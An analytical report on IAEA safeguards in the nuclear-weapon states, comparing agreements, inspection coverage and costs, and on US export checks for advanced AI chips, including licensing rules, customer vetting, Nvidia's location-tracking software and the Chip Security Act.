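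### France

France did not join the NPT until 1992, so it had no part in the bargain that the American and British offers were meant to secure. It still signed a safeguards agreement with Euratom and the IAEA in July 1978, which took effect on 12 September 1981. In the preamble, France said it wanted to encourage more states to accept safeguards.

The French government gave its own parliament a more practical reason for the agreement. France needed a legal basis for admitting IAEA inspectors, according to the government's explanation in the Sénat's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation d'un Accord entre la France* (1980). International trade in nuclear materials and services was growing, and exporters wanted assurance that customers would not use their goods to make bombs. Most asked for inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, but some asked the same of every customer as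 a matter of principle. France had already accepted such conditions in some of its nuclear cooperation agreements and expected to accept more.

The government assured senators that it alone would decide whether to import material on those terms. Material not covered by a promise of peaceful use could still be used for weapons.

The scope of the agreement matches this purpose. Under Article 1, safeguards cover only the material that France designates, and France can remove a plant from its list at any time if it informs Euratom and the IAEA beforehand. France borrowed the form of the British agreement of 1976 but left out the promise to open the whole civilian industry. The IAEA's *Texte de l'Accord conclu le 27 juillet 1978 entre la France* (1981) refers to the British agreement in its preamble, and gives the IAEA the same "right and obligation" and its Board the same power to act when inspectors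 cannot verify.

### The Soviet Union and China

The Soviet Union refused in 1967 to admit inspectors to its territory. In 1982 it offered to open some of its civilian plants, and it signed an agreement on 21 February 1985. The agreement entered into force on 10 June of that year, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985* (1985).

The Soviet Union's stated reasons were close to the American one. It wanted to promote wide membership of the NPT, encourage more states to accept safeguards, and help the IAEA develop its methods. Von Baeckmann says the agreement particularly emphasised the last of these aims.

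The Soviet list contained several nuclear power stations and research reactors but no fuel or enrichment plants. Inspectors could learn something from a modern Soviet reactor, but inspecting one did little to share the burden that Japanese and West German companies had complained about.

China joined the IAEA in 1984 and announced at the agency's General Conference in September 1985 that it would open some of its civilian plants to safeguards. It signed an agreement in 1988, which took effect on 18 September 1989, according to the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989). Like France, China was not yet a member of the NPT. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the offer as part of the country's effort to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and says China has put forward "some nuclear facilities" for safeguards.

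Indonesia, a non-nuclear-weapon state, welcomed these limited offers. It told the UN General Assembly in 1985 that the Soviet and Chinese decisions showed confidence in the IAEA's safeguards, according to the UN record of the debate. It did not complain that both countries were opening only part of their nuclear industries.

### The five agreements compared

The most recent comparison is in the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026*, which draws on the IAEA's annual report for 2024. The last column counts facilities that were under IAEA safeguards or held safeguarded material in 2024. The US figure for listed facilities comes from the NRC and dates from December 2020. The Hiroshima report gives a comparable total only for France.

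| State | Agreement in force | Scope | Right to withdraw plants or material | Visits under the Additional Protocol | Facilities listed | Under safeguards, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1978; replaced in 2020 | All civilian facilities, except for national security | At any time, for national security reasons | Limited | – | 3 |
| United States | 1980 | All civilian facilities, except for national security | At any time, for any reason | Similar to those in non-nuclear-weapon states, except for national security | Close to 300 | 1 |
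| France | 1981 | Material that France designates | At any time | Limited | 17 | 3 |
| Russia | 1985 | Facilities that Russia names | At any time, with notice | None | – | 1 |
| China | 1989 | Facilities that China names | Permitted | None | – | 2 |

The United States made the widest offer and lists far more plants than France, yet the IAEA applied safeguards at only one American facility, a government store. In France, it applied them at three large industrial plants: the reprocessing plant at La Hague, the Georges Besse enrichment plant and a plant at Marcoule that makes fuel containing plutonium. In Britain, it applied them at an enrichment plant and two stores.

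The amount of inspection work also varies. Inspectors made 10 visits to the three French plants in 2024 and spent 61 working days there. The British nuclear regulator counted 37 IAEA inspections in its annual report for that year. The IAEA does not publish the number of inspections in each nuclear-weapon state, so the totals for Russia and China are harder to establish.

The overall coverage has hardly changed since the 1980s. In 1986, before China had an agreement, the IAEA inspected nine facilities in the other four countries:

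- United States: a fuel plant and two power reactors
- United Kingdom: a centrifuge enrichment plant, a spent-fuel pond and a plutonium store
- France: a spent-fuel pond at a reprocessing plant
- Soviet Union: a power reactor and a research reactor

In 2024 the total for all five countries was ten. The IAEA carried out checks at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide that year.

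According to von Baeckmann, IAEA inspections in the nuclear-weapon states took about 900 inspector-days in 1986, compared with about 7,400 in the non-nuclear-weapon states. In the early discussions, some participants had suggested that the IAEA spend between a fifth and a third of what it would cost to inspect every civilian plant in the nuclear-weapon states. Von Baeckmann wrote that the IAEA had never reached that level.

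Safeguards coverage in China has shrunk. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA had two Chinese power reactors under safeguards in 2017 but only one in 2018. A research reactor was on the list of safeguarded facilities for 2021 but not for 2024. The remaining power reactor and enrichment plant are a small part of a nuclear industry that has grown quickly.

All five countries have an Additional Protocol, but the protocols differ even more than the main agreements do. China signed its protocol in December 1998, six months after the United States, and the IAEA published the text in April 2002, almost seven years before the American one. But the Chinese and Russian protocols only require the governments to provide information. They do not let inspectors make the short-notice visits that the American protocol allows.

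### Inspections that suppliers and customers demanded

Some of these inspections exist because a trading partner insisted on them. Russia supplied China with two uranium enrichment plants, and Arms Control Wonk reported in 2013 that the IAEA applied safeguards at one of them because Russia had required it in the supply agreement. The NPT did not oblige Russia to do so, because the treaty requires safeguards only on exports to non-nuclear-weapon states.

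France and Britain have accepted inspections for the sake of foreign customers of their reprocessing plants, which chemically separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. A foreign electricity company that sends its fuel to these plants leaves plutonium in a country that makes nuclear weapons, at least until the plutonium is returned. Some reprocessing contracts therefore require IAEA safeguards on the plutonium.

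The French agreement lets France meet such conditions without keeping foreign material apart from its own. Like the American agreement, it sets a minimum. Under Article 23, France must keep under safeguards the equivalent of what its earlier agreements would have covered. If France later accepts a new supply agreement that requires safeguards, it must consult Euratom and the IAEA about extending the arrangement to that material. France can therefore substitute its own plutonium for a supplier's, as long as inspectors can check an equivalent quantity.

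The same article deals with mixing. Suppose a plant combines 300 kg of uranium under safeguards with 700 kg that is not. The IAEA's procedures apply to all 1,000 kg while the materials are mixed. If the plant loses 10 kg in processing, the safeguarded uranium made up 30% of the original mixture and bears 30% of the loss:

300 − (0.3 × 10) = 297 kg

After the plant separates the materials again, 297 kg must remain under safeguards.

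These commitments make an inspection harder to end. France may normally withdraw material at any time, but it cannot go below the equivalent amount without breaking Article 23. It could also lose business if it broke a customer's contract. A general offer gives foreign companies no similar leverage over the government that made it.

They also explain much of what inspectors did. Von Baeckmann wrote that a major part of the effort in the nuclear-weapon states in 1986 went to facilities that the IAEA had selected to fulfil obligations under other agreements. Only some of the work served to show that companies in these countries faced the same burden as their competitors. According to Arms Control Wonk, the IAEA's policy until 2009 was to add inspections in nuclear-weapon states only if they brought a specific benefit or a member state was willing to pay.

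### Why the others followed

Von Baeckmann concluded from the preambles to the first four agreements that the main motive was to persuade other states to accept safeguards. But preambles are weak evidence of motive because they record what governments were willing to tell each other. The French preamble mentions encouraging safeguards elsewhere, but the government's explanation to parliament is mostly about what France needed in order to trade.

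The case for direct American influence is strongest for Britain. But the two allies coordinated their offers more than one imitated the other, since neither government was responding to an offer the other had made independently.

The Soviet Union may have followed the American example more closely than France did. Its stated purpose was similar, and its agreement, like the American one, gave the IAEA a right but not an obligation to apply safeguards. But it did not make an offer until 15 years after Johnson's speech. Pressure from non-nuclear-weapon states could also have contributed, as NPT members were due to review the treaty in 1985. At the review conference, held after the Soviet agreement had entered into force, they expressed satisfaction that four of the five nuclear-weapon states now had agreements.

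China had its own reasons to make an offer in 1985. It had just joined the IAEA, and in July it had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Admitting inspectors would have helped China present itself as a responsible trading partner. The Soviet agreement had taken effect three months before China's offer, leaving China the only nuclear-weapon state without one. The timing is consistent with all of these reasons, so it does not establish which mattered most.

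Pressure has had less effect on the number of inspections. In 2010 NPT members called for wider safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states, "in the most economic and practical way possible". In June 2013 a member of the IAEA's Board asked all five to expand their agreements, especially to cover more enrichment and reprocessing plants. At an NPT meeting in 2025, the non-aligned countries went further and called for comprehensive safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states, which none of the five has accepted.

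## Was the offer substantive or symbolic?

The offer contributed most to its first aim, bringing industrial countries into the NPT, although other causes probably had more influence on when they joined. It also gave inspectors a few valuable chances to develop their methods. American fuel manufacturers shared some of the burden of inspection until 1992, but since then they have had little beyond paperwork. Inspectors learned almost nothing about the American weapons programme, which the agreement did not require them to investigate.

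### When the main objectors joined

More than 50 countries signed the NPT on 1 July 1968, the day it opened for signature, but West Germany, Italy and Japan were not among them.

| | Signed | Ratified | Comprehensive safeguards in force | From ratification to the American agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 1969 | May 1975 | 1977 | 5 years 7 months |
| West Germany | November 1969 | May 1975 | 1977 | 5 years 7 months |
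| Japan | February 1970 | June 1976 | 1977 | 4 years 6 months |

All three governments had known about Johnson's offer for more than a year before they signed. In West Germany, a change of government explains when it signed better than the offer does. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister in Chancellor Kiesinger's coalition, strongly opposed the treaty. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, Kiesinger's government feared that an early debate about signing would leave lasting resentment. Willy Brandt, who supported the treaty, became chancellor in October 1969, and his government signed the next month.

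The best sign that the offer had some effect in Bonn is that German objections changed. In January 1968 Kiesinger told his defence advisers that West Germany should be a "good ally" and not obstruct the treaty, but he wanted it to last a much shorter time. That spring his government sought assurances that the treaty would not interfere with NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, in which the allies discuss nuclear strategy. The complaint that American competitors would escape inspection, a major one a few months earlier, does not appear in the published summaries of these exchanges.

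The offer may have settled that complaint, but other explanations are possible. Six weeks after Johnson's speech, the Soviet Union accepted the American inspection article of 2 November, which West Germany had preferred to the alternatives. That removed much of the immediate threat to Euratom. The documents also come from a narrow search of State Department files, as the National Security Archive acknowledges, so they may omit later German complaints about trade.

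Italy's president welcomed the offer within days, but American intelligence analysts reported in 1968 that Italian unhappiness with the treaty "runs strong". They attributed it to the "second-class status" of countries without nuclear weapons, which inspections of American plants could not change.

The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation claims that the offers were "instrumental". For Japan, the evidence is mostly the public statements the bureau cites. Japan had been willing to accept the proposed inspection articles before Johnson spoke, and it signed the treaty only a month before it took effect.

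### Other reasons to ratify

The treaty obliged a country to accept inspections only once it ratified. The three governments waited five to six and a half years after signing to do so, and in that time two other settlements reduced the burden they had feared.

The first was the model safeguards agreement of 1971. It limited inspectors' access and time in a plant, and directed the IAEA to concentrate on material that a country could readily turn into weapons and check other material as little as possible. These limits protected German and Japanese manufacturers whether or not inspectors ever visited their American competitors.

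The second was Euratom's safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons signed it in April 1973, and it took effect in February 1977. Euratom kept its own inspectors, and the IAEA agreed to coordinate its work with theirs to avoid duplication. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg then ratified the NPT together in May 1975. The Euratom agreement is the most likely reason all five acted at once, since it was recent and concerned them all, while the American offer had been open since 1967. Japan sought terms as good as Euratom's and ratified thirteen months later.

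The allies also depended on the United States for protection and for reactor fuel. In April 1968 Nicholas Katzenbach, a senior State Department official, asked the defence secretary to assure NATO allies that the treaty would not interfere with their nuclear planning. The treaty's export rule added to the pressure. The need for American uranium gave a German electricity company a stronger reason to want a safeguards agreement than any inspection in South Carolina could.

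Australia is another example of how much domestic politics mattered. It led the group that worked out how to apply the American and British offers at reasonable cost, but its prime minister had opposed giving up the option of nuclear weapons for 25 years. According to the National Security Archive, Australia signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but ratified it only in 1973, after the Labor Party had come to power.

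The State Department's claim holds if "instrumental" means that the offer helped, but it is too strong if it means that the offer was decisive. In 1967, Brandt and the Canadians both described voluntary inspections as part of an acceptable bargain. In the safeguards talks that ended in 1971, Italy, Japan and West Germany were still endorsing proposals on how the IAEA should carry out the offers, which suggests that they saw some value in them. The State Department also handled the American side of the bargain, so it had reason to view the results favorably.

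### Ratifying before any American inspection

West Germany and Italy ratified the treaty sixteen months before the IAEA's Board approved the American agreement, and Japan three months before. Their comprehensive safeguards took effect in 1977, according to the IAEA data in the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace report and the date of the Euratom agreement. The IAEA did not select its first American plants until early 1981. So for three to four years, German, Italian and Japanese companies were in the position their governments had complained about in 1967, and all three countries stayed in the treaty.

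The IAEA had not yet carried out any inspections in the United States under the agreement when these countries ratified, so the offer could have influenced them only as a promise.

The governments had some reason to trust the offer. Johnson had made it in public, and two later presidents had repeated it. The United States had not broken its word by 1976, because the offer's terms required other countries to accept safeguards first. The governments may also have cared less whether the United States kept its promise, because the model agreement had made inspection less threatening. The order of events fits either explanation.

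Ratification also weakened the allies' bargaining position. Once a government had ratified, it could no longer hold out for better terms. It could only complain or threaten to leave the treaty, and leaving over the timetable for inspecting American fuel plants would have been out of all proportion. The United States still concluded the agreement, which is some evidence of its good faith, although keeping the promise under that agreement required very little of it.

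### The price of equal inspection

Sceptics can point out that in 2020 the IAEA was inspecting one of nearly 300 listed American facilities. The usual reply is that inspecting them all would cost a great deal and reveal little. Arms Control Wonk reports three estimates of the cost, all connected with proposals for a treaty banning the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons.

| Estimate | What it covered | Result |
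|---|---|---|
| IAEA internal calculation, soon after 1993 | All civilian nuclear activities in the five nuclear-weapon states | More than twice the IAEA's annual safeguards budget |
| Brookhaven National Laboratory, 1996 | All nuclear material at about 875 locations in those five states, India, Pakistan and Israel | 35,000 person-days of inspection a year, against 8,200 at the time |
| Views in Vienna, 2013 | Verification of a production ban | About three times the safeguards budget, perhaps over $300 million a year |

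Brookhaven's figure is a little over four times the IAEA's workload at the time and works out at 40 person-days per location. It covers eight countries and is not limited to civilian material, so it is not an estimate for Johnson's offer. The IAEA's calculation is closer to what critics of the voluntary offers want, but Arms Control Wonk does not give the assumptions behind it. Both figures are higher than the rough 1970–71 forecast, which covered only the United States and Britain and put the extra cost at about the size of the safeguards budget.

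The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024) that the IAEA had a regular budget of about $418 million in 2022 and allocated $161 million of it to safeguards. The United States contributed $105 million, or about a quarter of the regular budget.

If the IAEA's ratio from the 1990s still held, inspecting all civilian activities in the five nuclear-weapon states would cost at least another $322 million a year. If that cost were shared like the regular budget, the United States would pay about $81 million and the other members about $241 million. The IAEA would find the money hard to raise, because it tries to limit the growth of its budget and already relies on voluntary contributions for some of its safeguards work.

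This is a good argument against inspecting everything, but by 1971 the main objectors had settled for Australia's narrower proposal. It is easy to put an upper limit on what that proposal would cost in the fuel industry, because only three American plants make fuel for commercial power reactors.

Suppose each of the three holds 500,000 kg of uranium enriched to 4%, fifty times as much as the imaginary plant used earlier. That is 800 effective kilograms, and the agreement's limit on routine inspection would be:

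100 + (0.4 × 800) = 420 inspector-days a year

Full inspection of all three would then take at most 1,260 days, or about 15% of the IAEA's workload in 1996. The real figure would probably be much lower, since inspectors spent only 61 days at three large French plants in 2024. The IAEA could therefore inspect the American fuel manufacturers, at least in turn, as it did in the 1980s.

The IAEA's policy explains the lack of inspections better than the cost of equal treatment does. Until at least 2009, the agency wanted a specific benefit or a government that would pay before it added a plant in a nuclear-weapon state. The agreement's stated purpose was to show foreign manufacturers that they were being treated fairly, but the IAEA evidently did not consider that enough of a benefit.

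The light burden of inspection also weakens the complaint. If a large plant has to accept only a few weeks of visits a year, an American competitor gains little by escaping them. Since 1967, the United States has not shared the burden equally, but the burden has probably been smaller than either side expected.

### What partial inspection can verify

Inspecting one more American plant adds little. According to Arms Control Wonk, inspections would be more valuable if the IAEA covered every civilian plant in a nuclear-weapon state, because it could then give some assurance that civilian material was not going into weapons. The inspections would be far more valuable if the country had also agreed to stop making material for bombs.

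Suppose a country has ten civilian stores, each holding 1,000 kg of plutonium, and a separate military stockpile. If inspectors visit one store and find everything in place, they have checked a tenth of the civilian plutonium. The government could still have sent plutonium from any of the other nine to a weapons factory.

If inspectors visit all ten, they can establish that no civilian plutonium is missing, which is useful to a foreign supplier who sold uranium on condition that nobody used it in weapons. The inspections don't show how many bombs the country is making, because its military reactors can supply the plutonium. Inspectors can help show that the country's stock of bomb material is no longer growing only if the government has promised to stop military production and has also opened the relevant military plants.

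Johnson's offer allowed for the second of these arrangements at most, and the IAEA never came close to using the offer in full. The United States also kept the right to withdraw material from safeguards, which weakened even this arrangement because inspectors could only confirm that the government had given notice. Adrian Fisher had made much the same objection in Geneva in 1966, before he helped to promote the offer, so American officials knew from the start that other countries would learn little about American weapons from the inspections.

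The inspections of surplus weapons material achieved more, because down-blending made a known quantity of uranium harder to use in a bomb. But they depended on a separate decision in 1993 and on US funding.

### When a gesture is informative

A government's gesture is evidence of its intentions only if a government with different intentions would have been less likely to make it. Political scientists call such a gesture a costly signal. It would require an insincere government to give up too much, even if it requires little of a sincere one.

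Suppose foreign governments think it equally likely that Washington is sincere, meaning that it will let its companies be inspected as their competitors are, or insincere, meaning that it only wants signatures on the treaty. A sincere government always makes the offer. If an insincere one always makes it too, the offer changes nothing, and the chance that Washington is sincere stays at 50%. If an insincere government would make the offer only one time in ten, because it fears the consequences, the chance rises to:

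0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 91%

Johnson's speech was close to the first case. Other countries had to accept safeguards before the United States did anything, and the national security exclusion had no clear limits. An insincere president could have made the same speech and faced almost no immediate consequences. He would have risked embarrassment if the United States later broke its promise, but by then the treaty would have been in force.

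The agreement made the offer somewhat riskier, because it let the IAEA choose which plants to inspect. A government that expected inspectors to steal its companies' secrets would not want to list a plant that the IAEA could select. The expected harm from listing a plant is the chance of selection multiplied by the damage an inspection would do. In the 1980s the IAEA inspected five American fuel manufacturers in turn, so a manufacturer had good reason to expect a visit. When the IAEA is inspecting one facility out of nearly 300, even an insincere government can list almost everything it owns with little risk. The offer has therefore become weaker evidence of sincerity as inspections have dwindled, although its text has not changed.

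The right to remove a plant from the list also limits the burden of the offer, but using it would attract attention. If the United States had removed each fuel plant as soon as the IAEA selected it, foreign governments would have concluded that the offer was insincere. Keeping those plants on the list during several years of inspections was therefore better evidence of sincerity than listing them in the first place.

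The most convincing case is the Portsmouth centrifuge plant, where inspectors could visit the cascade halls unannounced. A government that believed inspections would expose its technology to rivals would have had strong reason to leave Portsmouth off the list. Listing it was an imperfect signal because the United States had helped design the rules for those visits and wanted foreign manufacturers to accept them too. Still, the plant's inclusion supported the claim relevant to the trade complaint, that a company could admit inspectors without losing its secrets.

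Opening civilian plants to inspectors could not reassure anyone that the United States had renounced nuclear weapons, because it openly possessed them and intended to keep them. Critics who call the offer symbolic are right that inspectors learned nothing about American bombs, but Johnson had not promised that they would.

### Help for inspectors elsewhere

Inspectors can test their methods in a nuclear-weapon state as well as in any other. To try out an instrument, they need a real plant and a cooperative operator who can say what the correct reading should be. Portsmouth gave them the opportunity to test methods for centrifuge plants.

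The United States can also help the IAEA in ways that don't require the agency to select an American plant under the 1977 agreement. According to GAO, the US support programme gave the IAEA $31 million in cash and other assistance in 2022, in response to more than 100 requests. Over $103 million more went to domestic activities that indirectly helped safeguards, including research into new technology. Another 22 countries and the European Commission have their own support programmes.

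The offer adds legal access to working industrial plants under the same procedures that inspectors use abroad. That access could become more useful as companies build new kinds of reactor. IAEA officials and other specialists told GAO that methods for inspecting these reactors could be complex, expensive and slow to develop. The IAEA would still have to find the staff and money to use American plants for this work.

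### The demand for wider inspections

Governments have raised the lack of equal safeguards since the 1980s at NPT review conferences, which members hold about every five years to assess how the treaty is working. Their most recent agreed text on the subject, Action 30 of the 2010 conference, called for "the wider application of safeguards" to civilian plants in the nuclear-weapon states.

Action 30 contained little that anyone could enforce. It referred to the existing voluntary agreements and called for the IAEA's resources to be taken into account, but set no date or number of plants. As Arms Control Wonk points out, the conference worked by consensus, so the five nuclear-weapon states had to accept every word. Under the second half of the action, comprehensive safeguards should apply to everyone "once the complete elimination of nuclear weapons has been achieved", which meant that full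 equality would have to wait for disarmament.

The issue came up again before the 2026 conference, which met in New York from 27 April to 22 May. Twelve countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany and Japan, argued in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026) that members should carry out all their earlier commitments in full. That general wording covers Action 30. They said progress on disarmament was particularly inadequate.

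Speaking for the Arab Group at the conference, Egypt proposed a new paragraph, 11 bis, to recall the call for wider safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states. Egypt argued that the text should not emphasize only countries without nuclear weapons, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026). Brazil supported the proposal. Egypt also wanted the document to repeat the treaty's rule that safeguards must not hamper economic development, so the economic concern remained. But it argued for paragraph 11 bis as a matter of balance between the two classes of state, and did not mention companies losing orders to American competitors.

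The conference decided nothing on the matter because it failed to agree on a final document. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts but did not put the last one forward for adoption. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to a single regional issue, Iran. The American delegate said the United States would have accepted the fourth draft and blamed Iran for preventing a decision.

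The drafts had already lost much of their disarmament content. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that negotiators removed or weakened passages on halting the production of material for weapons and on dismantling or converting the plants that make it. Inspections in nuclear-weapon states would be most valuable with those measures in place. This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document, so members who want wider safeguards can still rely only on the 2010 wording.

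Arms Control Wonk concluded in 2013 that even a large increase in inspections in the nuclear-weapon states could reduce the sense of unfairness only to a limited extent, and would probably not persuade reluctant countries to back a ban on nuclear tests or on making material for bombs. Most non-nuclear-weapon states cared more about disarmament than about who received inspectors.

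## What checks are buyers of advanced AI chips asked to accept, and who objects?

Foreign buyers of advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models, may need an American export licence and may have to find out who is renting their computers. By early December 2026 Congress was also close to requiring a way to verify the location of exported chips. None of these duties applies to chips installed in the United States, so the exporting country is again exempt from checks it asks others to accept. Most public objections concern cost, security and sovereignty, so it is largely unclear whether buyers resent the exemption itself.

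### Who controls the supply

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. Five places supply the parts of the process that are hardest to replace.

| | Leading companies | What they supply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia, AMD | Most chip designs |
| Taiwan | TSMC | Manufacture of nearly all the most advanced AI chips |
| South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung | Most of the high-speed memory that sits beside the processor |
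| Netherlands | ASML | The only machines that print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron | Machines that coat and etch silicon wafers |

All five have export controls, but the United States sets most of the conditions chip buyers face, because it applies its rules to many chips made abroad with American technology. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), such a chip stays under American rules even after a foreign company builds it into a foreign server.

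Congress wants to extend this reach to chipmaking equipment. Under the proposed Match Act, American officials would first negotiate with allies over sales to China, then impose controls directly on the allies' companies. The Dutch have a lot to lose, since ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

### Licences, customer checks and reports

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies can get round the restrictions by smuggling chips through a third country, or by renting computing power from a data centre there, which was legal until recently. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that runs data centres in Malaysia, raises both concerns. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). American and Singaporean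 authorities are investigating whether any of the chips went to China. Megaspeed denies that any did.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule aimed at both routes. The rule took effect three days later and requires a licence for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS decides case by case and considers how well the country enforces its own export controls.

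A company headquartered in the United States does not need this licence for its data centres in the five countries, provided that BIS receives monthly reports. These list the parties to each sale and their parent companies, the destination, the product, the quantity and the computing power. A Malaysian cloud company therefore has to wait for permission to buy chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without a licence.

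The rule also covers renting. A supplier needs a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or about twenty other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800:

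12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure, about 750. That is a small part of a modern AI data centre, so the limit affects any operator with a substantial Chinese customer.

Suppliers must obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the operator cannot provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. After delivery, an operator that wants to rent more than the limit to a Chinese company must ask BIS first, even though it already owns the chips. Operators that were renting above the limit before the rule have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

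BIS also makes end-use visits to check a buyer before granting a licence or to confirm after delivery that the goods are where they should be. It has few officers abroad to do this, and they need the host government's cooperation. Malaysia has started to collect its own information. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use.

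### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Location verification is a technical check that an exported chip is where its buyer says it is. A supplier could repeat it every day, whereas an official can count chips only during a visit.

A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number using a secret key stored on the chip and returns the result. The signature identifies the chip, and because the number is new each time, nobody can record a reply and reuse it.

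The server measures how long the exchange takes. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling in each direction, so the chip is at most about 1,000 km away:

200 × (10 ÷ 2) = 1,000 km

The chip is usually much closer than the reply time suggests, because cables do not run straight and equipment on the route adds delay. Delay can never make a chip seem nearer than it is. If the server is in Singapore, for example, a 10-millisecond reply shows that the chip is not in China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km away. A 30-millisecond reply proves much less, since the chip could be in China or across the strait in Malaysia on a slow connection. The supplier would then have to try again, use another server or send someone to look.

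A smuggler could try to shorten the response time with a private microwave link, since radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre. That would extend the limit to 1,500 km, which is still too short to reach Hainan. Extracting the secret key would be more serious, because another machine near the server could then use it to respond in place of a chip in China. A disconnected chip does not respond, so the supplier learns that it is missing but not where it went.

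Nvidia already has software, Fleet Intelligence, that reports where its chips are. Nvidia initially estimated location partly from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The software was optional when it appeared in December 2025. Nvidia later made it a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia, and on 30 November 2026 it said that all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States would have to use it.

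The software covers more than 100,000 processors, and Nvidia also plans physical inspections. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company has given no start date and has not explained how it will verify locations during government audits. BIS also wants the customer checks because a chip's location does not show who is using it.

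### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement rather than a condition set by a supplier. The version that reached the US Congress in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

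The act was not yet law in early December. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose approval they needed had agreed to include it, with minimal changes, in the final version of the annual defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass that bill, as they have every year for half a century.

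The fullest recent text is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the act's House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered in June. It gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on data-centre AI chips sent abroad. Despite the name, the mechanism need not be inside the chip. The department could accept any of these:

- periodic audits or stocktaking at the buyer's site
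- periodic statements from an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
- timed replies to a trusted server
- another method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip illegally

The department may keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, and may set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could also recommend looser export rules for countries whose chips carry the mechanisms, so a buyer might gain from accepting them.

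Under a clause near the end, nothing in the act directs the department to apply the act's requirements to chips in the United States, to require kill switches that would let someone disable a chip remotely, or to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The clause doesn't forbid these measures or change the department's other powers.

| Check | Who faces it abroad | Status, early December 2026 | Chips in the United States |
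|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Buyers in restricted countries, now including most in the five added in November | In force | Exempt |
| Customer checks | Data centres that receive exported AI chips | In force | Exempt |
| Nvidia's location software | Neoclouds outside the United States | Announced, with no start date | Voluntary |
| Chip Security Act | Owners of exported data-centre AI chips | Awaiting final passage | Exempt |

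Export law is meant to stop goods reaching the wrong country, so it has less reason to cover chips that stay in the United States, though chips bought there can still be smuggled abroad. In 2025 American prosecutors charged several people with buying Nvidia chips in the United States and shipping them to China illegally. Such smugglers would not install a location check before the chips left the country.

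### Objections about cost

Nvidia objected most forcefully on commercial grounds. It lobbied against the rule on remote access, and in July 2026 it said that such curbs could have "a material impact on our business", as quoted in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. An industry group that includes Nvidia had also called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

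The second argument became harder to make once Nvidia required its own customers to use tracking software. The company changed its position under heavy pressure, days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in the Senate, so the change is weak evidence that its commercial worries have gone. Nvidia now supports legislation to authorise the remote-access controls.

Nobody has yet published a good estimate of what the checks would cost a buyer. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the government's spending at only $12 million by 2031. Customers might switch to foreign chips without such checks, so Huizenga's text lets the department waive the requirements to protect American competitiveness if enough of those chips are on the market. The waiver would protect the seller, whereas in 1967 the buyers feared losing business to uninspected competitors.

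### Objections about secrecy and security

Chinese regulators worried that American chips might be used against their owners. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had such features, and Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. But the concern was reasonable, since lawmakers had proposed these features two months earlier.

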